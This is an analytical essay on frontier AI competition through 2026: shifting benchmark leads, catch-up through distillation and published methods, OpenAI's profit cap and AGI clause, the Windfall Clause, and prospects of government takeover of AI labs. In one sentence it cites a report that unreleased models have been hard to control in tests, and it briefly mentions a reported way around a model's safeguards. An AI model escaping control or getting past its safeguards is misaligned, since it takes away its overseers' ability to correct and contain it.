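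The lead changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index in September, although Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with GPT-6 Astra by October 23. Opus 5.5 was also first on Artificial Analysis's index on October 27, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it within days. Anthropic retook first place there by November 17 with Claude Fable 5.2, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second.

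Short leads like these make a permanent lead look less likely, but they may still make companies hurry, since a company a few weeks behind can reasonably hope to be first next month.

### The lead in customers

Commercial leads have followed technical ones only loosely. Anthropic passed OpenAI in valuation in May 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro topped Epoch AI's index. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, but Anthropic then had a disappointing quarter. Its revenue rose to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz writes that it struggled compared with OpenAI. He thinks its models had become less useful in practice relative to its rivals', and mentions that people disliked Opus 5 and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

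Anthropic's clear commercial advantage over OpenAI began to weaken within a few months. Customers seem to switch often. Tunguz, an investor, estimates that an AI model keeps at most about 40% of its customers by the fifth month, compared with about 90% for ordinary software. But many of those who leave probably switch to a newer model from the same company, so a company keeps more of its customers than any single model does.

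### Why rivals catch up

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning anything that would protect its lead, and that open models would overtake them both. Two months later Meta released Llama 2, an open model that scored 39.9 on a four-benchmark composite by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But by December 2024 another open model, DeepSeek V3, had nearly matched OpenAI's seven-month-old GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5.

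The memo was right that OpenAI couldn't keep its rivals away, but it has so far been wrong about open models, which have stayed a few months behind. On September 1, 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. The memo also predicted that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Perhaps a few months' difference matters to customers, since Anthropic's customers now pay it billions of dollars a month.

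Rivals catch up partly because companies publish what they learn. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept most of its method secret. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it worked, so anyone could try the same method. Developers also borrow smaller improvements. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, reads long documents with a technique from DeepSeek that skips the less relevant parts, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* explains.

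A company can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's better model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This gives it some of the benefit of the rival's research without repeating the work. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because the answers are only as good as the model that wrote them. It also works only if the company can query the better model.

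People also carry knowledge between companies, as Amodei's group did when it left OpenAI. Meta hired researchers from several of its rivals in 2025 and released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Applying Raschka's method to Epoch AI's scores puts Muse Spark two to four months behind the leaders, depending on whether we use the May or June estimates.

The leading companies also can't keep the best chips to themselves. Nvidia sells to most of them, Google supplies its own chips to Anthropic, and investors have funded several companies' purchases at once. Catching up can also take much less computing power than leading. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, and less than half of what OpenAI used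 for GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but the difference is large.

Copying explains only part of this. A simpler explanation for Z.ai's success, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that the company is very good at its job. It started in 2019 and has worked on the same line of models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

### Why the gaps may be larger than they look

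Very few companies are still competing for first place. In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models, but many of open ones. It also argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always trying to catch up.

Staying at the front now takes far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, yet xAI didn't stay at the front. It came second in the Arena votes of March 2026, but a month later its Grok 4.3 Beta scored lower on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, which was eight months old. Arena voters may prefer a model's answers even if it isn't especially capable.

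The leaders may also be able to gain advantages that followers can't copy. Anthropic has signed contracts for years of computing power, and a rival that raises money later may find the best data centers already full. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer that gives its model away usually sees much less of how people use it.

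Secrecy is probably the biggest problem with the measurements. Raschka measures each lag from a closed model's public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, but didn't release a model of the same class to everyone until Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon's Ergo is about six months behind Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as good in April, Ergo's true lag is closer to eight months.

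The delay before companies release their models may be growing. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, some of which they have had trouble controlling in tests. An outsider comparing public models in December could therefore be seeing where the companies stood some months earlier. But secrecy mostly hides how far the companies are ahead of the public. Since both are holding models back, it doesn't follow that either is far ahead of the other.

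AISI gave a related warning about its own results, noting that the closed models GLM-5.2 had matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and it couldn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly. The evidence since then is mixed. In August, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

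### Anthropic's forecast of 2023

Anthropic predicted in its fundraising deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had most of the best models in those years, and they are still ahead in December 2026.

The forecast has been fairly accurate if "anyone" meant newcomers. Meta and xAI have spent enormous sums without taking first place on Epoch AI's index, and no open-weight developer has taken it either. But some newcomers have come close. Moonshot, which started in 2023, the year of the deck, is about three months behind on Raschka's measure. That is roughly as long as two turns in first place on Epoch AI's index, so Moonshot does not seem too far behind to catch up.

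The forecast has been wrong so far, if "anyone" included the leaders' rivals. Anthropic lost first place to Google this autumn and regained it in about three weeks. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Anthropic had no model as good, but it surpassed GPT-4 in less than a year.

The deck was about the generations of models after 2026, so it could still turn out to be right, but only if something stops rivals from catching up as they have until now. A company might stop them by keeping its strongest models internal, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't access.

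## Profit caps, AGI clauses and windfall pledges

If the first company to reach AGI might keep its lead for good, somebody has to decide who gets the money. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI and researchers at Oxford proposed several answers. Most would cost a company almost nothing unless AI made it richer than any company in history. For example, an investor who signs away everything beyond a hundredfold return gives up very little in an ordinary business, which would hardly ever return that much.

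### A hundred times the money

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company that could take outside investment (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set a lower cap in later rounds.

TechCrunch calculated at the time that the cap on a $10 million investment would apply only after the investor had made $1 billion. If the investment earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees, in which case nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit.

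Investors also had to agree in writing that OpenAI's charter came before their returns. When the two conflicted, only board members without a financial stake could vote.

A cap could discourage recklessness as well as spread the wealth. An investor who has already made 100 times their money has no financial reason to risk a disaster for more. But few investors ever make that much, so a cap that high rarely affects their incentives. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI later negotiated lower caps investor by investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". By 2023 OpenAI had changed its rules so that the original cap would rise over time.

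### From a cap to a quarter share

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its board was reconsidering this structure, and argued that a successful business would make the nonprofit better funded (OpenAI, 2024). Opponents replied in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's founders had given it a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring that October, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

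Under the new structure, all shareholders own ordinary stock with no cap on returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. It will receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

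By these figures, the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, anyone who invested when it was worth less than $5 billion had already made more than 100 times their money. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and its stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). That is about a tenfold return, so an investor with a single-digit cap could also have reached it. OpenAI removed the caps at about the time they would have begun to cost investors substantial sums.

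Whether the nonprofit lost by this depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. Its earliest backers, including Microsoft, could claim at most about $100 billion, according to reports on documents that OpenAI gave investors. The table assumes that these investors would have taken the first $100 billion of profit and the nonprofit the rest. It leaves out employees, later investors and the Foundation's right to extra shares.

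| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit made a good trade in the view of someone who sees AI as a large but fairly normal business, but someone who expects a decisive prize would think it gave up most of what it had been promised in the case the cap was meant for. The extra shares would return some of that, but OpenAI describes them only as "significant".

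The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with holdings worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more stock. This makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about 0.025% of its assets, though it received its stock only in October. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the Foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. OpenAI has announced a $25 billion commitment by the Foundation to causes including science and health care.

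### What AGI meant to Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. According to Fortune (2019), it became the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI, and Brockman said that licensing early systems would pay for building AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

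OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Its leaders therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, or hint that they might, whenever they wanted better terms from Microsoft. Microsoft had a reason to insist on a strict definition and to prepare for being cut off. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

OpenAI's usual definition of AGI depends on what counts as economically valuable work, which is open to dispute. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial threshold. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors could claim, which was $100 billion. Under this definition, reaching AGI would mean being able to pay those investors their full capped return. The columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, had imagined the nonprofit's board saying "bye" to investors and handing them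 a check for that return.

By this definition, a very profitable advertising system might count as AGI, while a system that cured cancer at a loss might not. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights just by announcing a breakthrough, and it had a new reason to pursue profitable uses of AI. Microsoft had a reason to help, since the profits would come before it lost its rights. The two companies could still have disagreed about forecasts, because the systems only had to be capable of making the money, not to have made it already.

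By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The two companies agreed in October that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032, including post-AGI models.

OpenAI explained that Microsoft's share of its revenue would still end once the panel confirmed AGI. That share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so OpenAI had a strong reason to persuade the panel that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to argue that it hadn't. But Microsoft now had much less to lose if the panel sided with OpenAI.

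Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, as Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* reported. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* concluded that the arms race was now on "in a way it's never been before". By June 2026 Microsoft was developing its own frontier models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Microsoft might have done so anyway, but a partner that expects to lose access to AGI has a reason to build its own.

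In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but they amended the deal again two months later. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft its share through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but OpenAI can license other companies too. Willison concluded that this ended the AGI clause. When OpenAI's leaders spoke of AGI's arrival that September, such a claim no longer affected what the company owed Microsoft.

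### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made its most direct promise about racing in its charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The following year, OpenAI warned investors that it was willing to merge with such a project even if the investors got nothing.

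This promise suits someone who wants a careful group to build AGI and doesn't mind which one. Brockman once said of OpenAI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark that Not For Private Gain quotes. Two careful companies that both felt this way would have little reason to cut corners.

But OpenAI didn't say who would estimate the odds or decide whether a rival's values were good enough. It also didn't say whether assisting meant handing over chips and researchers or just offering advice, because it planned to work out the details case by case. In the same charter, it committed itself to staying at the cutting edge, so it had to compete hard until it stopped to assist a rival.

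The trigger also works best when one project is clearly ahead. The lead has recently changed hands every few weeks, so a company in second place can always convince itself that it will soon be first again. The rival must seem trustworthy too. Anthropic might be the natural candidate, but its founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders, and Altman seems unlikely to put his researchers at Amodei's disposal.

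The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but Altman's statement of principles from that April doesn't mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. This approach may be more practical, since companies can slow down together without agreeing on who is winning, but it commits OpenAI to much less than the charter does.

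### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed plan for sharing the profits from AI. It proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits in any year when those profits reach roughly 1% of the world's economic output. The main purpose was to spread the wealth if AI put many people out of work and enriched a few companies' shareholders. OpenAI helped pay for the research.

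Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume a world economy of $100 trillion.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket to give away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $10 trillion | 50% |

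A company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $400 billion on the last $2 trillion. It would give away $409 billion in total, about 14% of its profit. A company that made a profit of $100 billion in a single year would have met Microsoft's old definition of AGI but would owe nothing.

American company directors have a duty to act in the company's interest, but O'Keefe and colleagues think directors could lawfully sign a windfall pledge. They argue that windfall profits are so unlikely that the pledge costs very little on average, and that it may earn goodwill from employees, customers and governments. This argument is weaker for a company that expects to win a decisive prize, because a board that expects trillions in profit would also expect the pledge to be expensive.

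*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack) examines how a pledge would affect a race. It adds the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A second number, d, measures how little the companies care about what the donations achieve. It is 0 if they value donated money as much as their own winnings and 1 if the donations are worth nothing to them. The companies then behave as if their enmity, e, had changed to:

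e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

For example, a leader with full enmity and a lead of 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.3 without a pledge, and so face a 70% chance of disaster. If the winner has to give away half the prize and d is 0.2, the effective enmity falls to 0.56, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.54 and the chance of disaster falls to 46%. But the 14% that a company would give away on a $3 trillion profit raises the safety level to only 0.34. The pledge would have to cover about three quarters of the prize to make this leader fully safe.

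If d is 1, a pledge of any size leaves companies just as tempted to cut corners. The winner keeps less, but it also has less to lose in a disaster. The pledge slows the race only if the companies care what happens to the money they give away.

Bova and colleagues find that companies would often be better off signing a Windfall Clause, especially when the race is dangerous. In their version, no company owes anything unless all its competitors have signed too. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals were. But a company could stay in the agreement until it won and then refuse to pay, and they acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

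*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises a different objection, that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers by giving them more power over the money than they would have under ordinary corporate governance. A chief executive who expects to help direct a trillion dollars of charity might be more eager to win than one whose shareholders would get all the money. O'Keefe and colleagues do want to protect the fund from improper influence, so the strength of the objection depends largely on whether managers can be kept from influencing it.

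### Giving away a fortune

Some founders have made similar promises about their own wealth. Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, and Altman signed it in 2024. The pledge is a public but unenforceable promise by very rich people to give away most of their fortunes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

These pledges may do a lot of good, but they do little to slow the race. A founder with $50 billion who gives away 80% still has $10 billion and usually chooses where the other $40 billion goes. Wanting to cure diseases with the money is a better reason to win than wanting to spend it on oneself.

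The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position. It controls OpenAI and is supposed to put the mission first, but its wealth depends on the company's share price, and it gets its extra shares only if that price rises more than tenfold. The old nonprofit had an even larger stake in a huge success. It would have received everything above the investors' caps, so the caps gave it more reason to want a decisive prize, even as they reduced that incentive for investors.

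### Whether sharing the money slows the race

In the earlier example of two companies, speeding up was worthwhile when first place was worth at least 50 more than second. Suppose first place is worth 1,000 and second place 5. If both companies cap their winnings at 100, the gap falls from 995 to 95, and they still race. The cap would have to be below 55 to make them stop. If only one company has such a cap, its rival will race anyway. Google never agreed to limit its shareholders' returns in response to OpenAI's cap.

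A profit cap also doesn't limit the power a company could gain from AGI. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, its founders quarreled over who would control AGI. Someone who fears that a careless rival will cause a catastrophe won't be reassured by the rival's promise to give its profits to charity. A cap might even make people feel better about racing. Altman defended the cap in the same remarks in which he imagined OpenAI capturing the light cone.

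The promises have also tended to weaken as more money has been at stake. Racing is expensive, so a company has to keep raising money from investors, who can ask for better terms each time. OpenAI created the capped-profit company to raise billions of dollars, then removed the cap to raise more. It revised the AGI clause as Microsoft's stake grew, and its leaders stopped mentioning the promise to help a rival once OpenAI had several serious rivals.

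Still, a promise can be useful even if people later renegotiate it. The nonprofit could demand a quarter of OpenAI in 2025 partly because it already had legal control of the company and a claim on all returns above the caps. Without those, it might have received only a small donation. The AGI clause also gave OpenAI something to trade, because the company had taken more than $13 billion from Microsoft without handing over permanent rights to whatever it eventually built.

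There is also a good argument for making such promises early, while no one knows who will win. Every company can then gain from an agreement to share, much as people buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. Once a company has won, it has no reason to sign. If Gan's model is right, even a partial pledge might slow the race more than the two-company example implies.

To have much effect on racing, though, a pledge would probably have to cover most of the prize and bind every serious competitor. Someone would also have to be strong enough to collect from the winner. A government could do this with a tax, which doesn't need the companies' consent. O'Keefe and colleagues support public solutions too, but point out that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them.

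## Expecting the government to take over

A government strong enough to tax the winner of the AI race could also take the technology. Some people therefore expect no private winner. They agree that superintelligence could give its owner power over everyone else, and conclude that no state would let a company keep it.

### The Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and compared it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

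He expected officials to do little for a while and then act suddenly, as they did over Covid in March 2020. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery that China had infiltrated the leading labs. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the companies would merge more or less "voluntarily", and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without the government having to own them.

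Aschenbrenner thought that startups couldn't keep their models safe from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argued that competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, while a merged project could use some of its lead to work on safety. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case about spies, and notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

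The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a more hesitant government. China steals a model from the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain. Some of the president's advisers want to nationalize OpenBrain, but he only tightens its security, partly because he fears slowing it down. In one of the two endings, he later uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. The government gains control over OpenBrain but also removes its competition.

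Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away. AI models have become very good at hacking, as he expected, but by December 2026 the companies hadn't merged and Congress hadn't paid for a national project.

### Control without ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the United States to tighten its control over AI companies in stages while leaving them in private hands. Officials would first demand information about training runs and safety tests. They would then want a say over who can use a model and whether the company can release it. Next, they would bring the companies into classified work and direct some of the companies' computing power. They would seriously consider seizing a company only after a crisis, or if the earlier stages had failed. The article calls this "soft nationalization" and argues that it is already under way.

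The Defense Production Act of 1950 could support several of these stages. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might use it to make companies accept defense contracts and to control who gets essential supplies. If the government took most of the computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the government hadn't nationalized any companies.

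President Trump has so far asked for much less than a takeover. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order inviting companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. But The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access whether or not the law requires it.

The government might also take control of a company without buying most of it. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) points out that two special shares will control Anthropic. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes. Neither carries any claim to Anthropic's economic value. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it seizes, but the price of these two shares might be far below the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic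 hoped to be worth when it went public. Porcaro admits that this legal approach would be novel and that a court might be skeptical.

### Skill, will and law

Even Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent. The atomic bomb project, his own precedent, started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first money from the US government, and then received only $6,000. Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for the project, thought slow officials delayed it by at least a year. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, it would be over before a delay that long had ended.

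Governments may also see no need to take over. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the example of electricity, which every weapons factory needs. Private inventors developed it, and armies buy it, as they buy steel and computers. The comparison is good if several companies sell similar AI, but it works less well if one company has a system that nobody else can match, since the government then can't buy the same thing elsewhere.

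Some opponents argue that a takeover would ruin what the government wanted to control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and warns that officials tend to protect what already exists. The best researchers might also leave. The Cairo Review argues that this danger restrains even China, which has far more power over its companies but needs their engineers to stay and experiment.

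A president would also face legal obstacles. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without Congress's approval, and Porcaro expects shareholders to argue that seizing an AI company would require it too. They would probably also dispute how much the government should pay them. These obstacles would matter less in an emergency, when Congress might be more willing to approve a takeover.

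### What a takeover would do to the prize

The prospect of a government takeover makes companies less eager to race only if it narrows the gap in value between first and second place. In the earlier two-company example, first place was worth 100, second place was worth 5, and companies sped up if the gap was more than 50. Suppose both companies now expect a 60% chance that the government will step in when one of them reaches AGI. The table compares three ways the government might treat them.

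| What the government does | Gap if it steps in | Expected gap | Do the companies race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays both companies the same | 0 | 38 | No |
| Pays each company what it was worth | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Gives the leader a contract worth 80 and its rival nothing | 80 | 86 | Yes |

The rule requiring full compensation protects investors if the government seizes their company, but it also leaves their incentive to race unchanged. Even paying every company the same amount might not stop the race. If first place were worth 1,000, the companies would keep racing unless they thought a takeover was about 95% likely.

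The contract could be worth a great deal. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707, its first successful jet airliner. He expects AI companies to sell civilian products too, once the most dangerous period has passed. A company that believed him would have a good reason to be ahead when the government chose its partners, and might hurry as a result.

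A takeover would affect founders and investors differently. If the government seized only Anthropic's two control shares, the founders would lose their power over AGI, but shareholders would keep their claim on the profits, so much of the commercial reward for winning would remain. Someone racing to keep AGI away from a careless rival might welcome or fear a takeover, depending on who was president.

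The chance of a takeover also depends on the size of a company's lead. A government has little reason to seize one of four similar companies, since it can buy from the other three. But a company far enough ahead to win for good would be very hard to replace, so the government would have the most reason to take it over. People who expect a company to win for good have to explain why the government would let it keep what it won.

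A takeover could also replace a race between companies with a race between countries. Aschenbrenner wants a national project partly so that democracies can beat authoritarian powers. That would leave fewer competitors, but countries may mind losing more than companies do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with full enmity can be as likely to cause a disaster as five teams with half as much, so merging the companies might not reduce the danger.

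*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast makes a government takeover more likely, because officials who come to see AI as a matter of national survival will take extraordinary measures. According to The Cairo Review, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested an alternative in which the United States would use its lead to build an international body for AI safety, possibly including China, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear programs.

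### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In February 2026, a defense official told Axios about the Pentagon's difficulty with Anthropic: "The problem for these guys is they are that good" (*The race to catch Claude*, 2026). The Pentagon considered Claude the best model available and thought replacing it would be costly. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to loosen Claude's military limits. Otherwise, the Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would require military contractors to certify that they didn't use Claude. Eight of the ten largest American companies were using Claude at the time.

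Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon went ahead. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026), and announced that it would no longer rely on a single provider. Having the best model hadn't made Anthropic too important to replace. Yet part of the government evidently still wanted Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos. The Cairo Review cites reports from the same month that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

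In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its freedom of speech, as Nolan reports. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the two courts considered designations under different laws. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

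The dispute is weak evidence that the government will take over AI companies. Officials punished Anthropic by refusing to buy from it, which they could do because OpenAI and others accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected. Those companies may have wanted to become the government's chosen contractor, but the Pentagon is a valuable customer even for a company that expects no takeover. The ruling does suggest that a chosen contractor might have to give up influence over its own model. If that influence counts as a risk, the government may want it for itself.

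The export controls of June 2026 are better evidence of how much officials can do without owning anything. The controls banned use by foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by taking Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline days after releasing Fable 5, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had warned officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

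The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). For more than two weeks, Anthropic had been worse off for having released such a capable model first. If officials often imposed such controls, a slight lead would be worth less. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have drawn that lesson, since it had released two successors to Fable 5 by mid-November.

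### Half the shares, or 5%

Several people have proposed public ownership of AI companies in 2026. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make the largest ones hand over half of their stock to a public fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The fund would give Americans dividends, votes and seats on company boards. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies and called the idea of making the public a partner "a beautiful thing". In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders went further with *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), which argues that market incentives have co-opted both companies. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize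 the AI Companies* (2026) and argued that oligarchs shouldn't control it.

Altman had privately pitched a government stake to Trump's officials well before Sanders announced his bill. He also asked to meet Sanders to discuss it, according to Euronews. By July, OpenAI was exploring a 5% stake for the government, as The American Bazaar reported in *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Altman may want the public to share in the profits, as he has written. But giving away 5% is also a cheap way to avoid losing 50%, and it might make officials more willing to help OpenAI.

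Amodei said in September that he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI, and suggested joint governance instead of control by the government alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, rejected nationalization because he feared it would fuse corporate and government power. The Cato Institute (2026) objected to both Sanders's and Trump's plans, warning that either could turn AI policy into a means of state control.

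A public stake wouldn't necessarily slow the race. If the government owned half of every AI company, the other shareholders would receive half as much from winning but also bear half as much of the loss from an accident, so they would have as much reason to hurry as before. Sanders's board seats might do more to slow it, provided the public's representatives cared about caution and didn't just want larger dividends.

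### Whether companies are acting on it

Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had spent six months warning technology leaders that "we're going to be nationalized," and he thought too many of them were relaxed about it. Anthropic's spending is some evidence that he was right, because its leaders would be taking a strange risk by committing to buy so much computing power if they expected to lose the company without fair payment.

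In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing, though Porcaro thinks Anthropic may have left out the cheaper kind of seizure he describes. Investors still paid more than Anthropic's original price range for its shares. They may have thought a takeover was unlikely, or expected the government to pay well.

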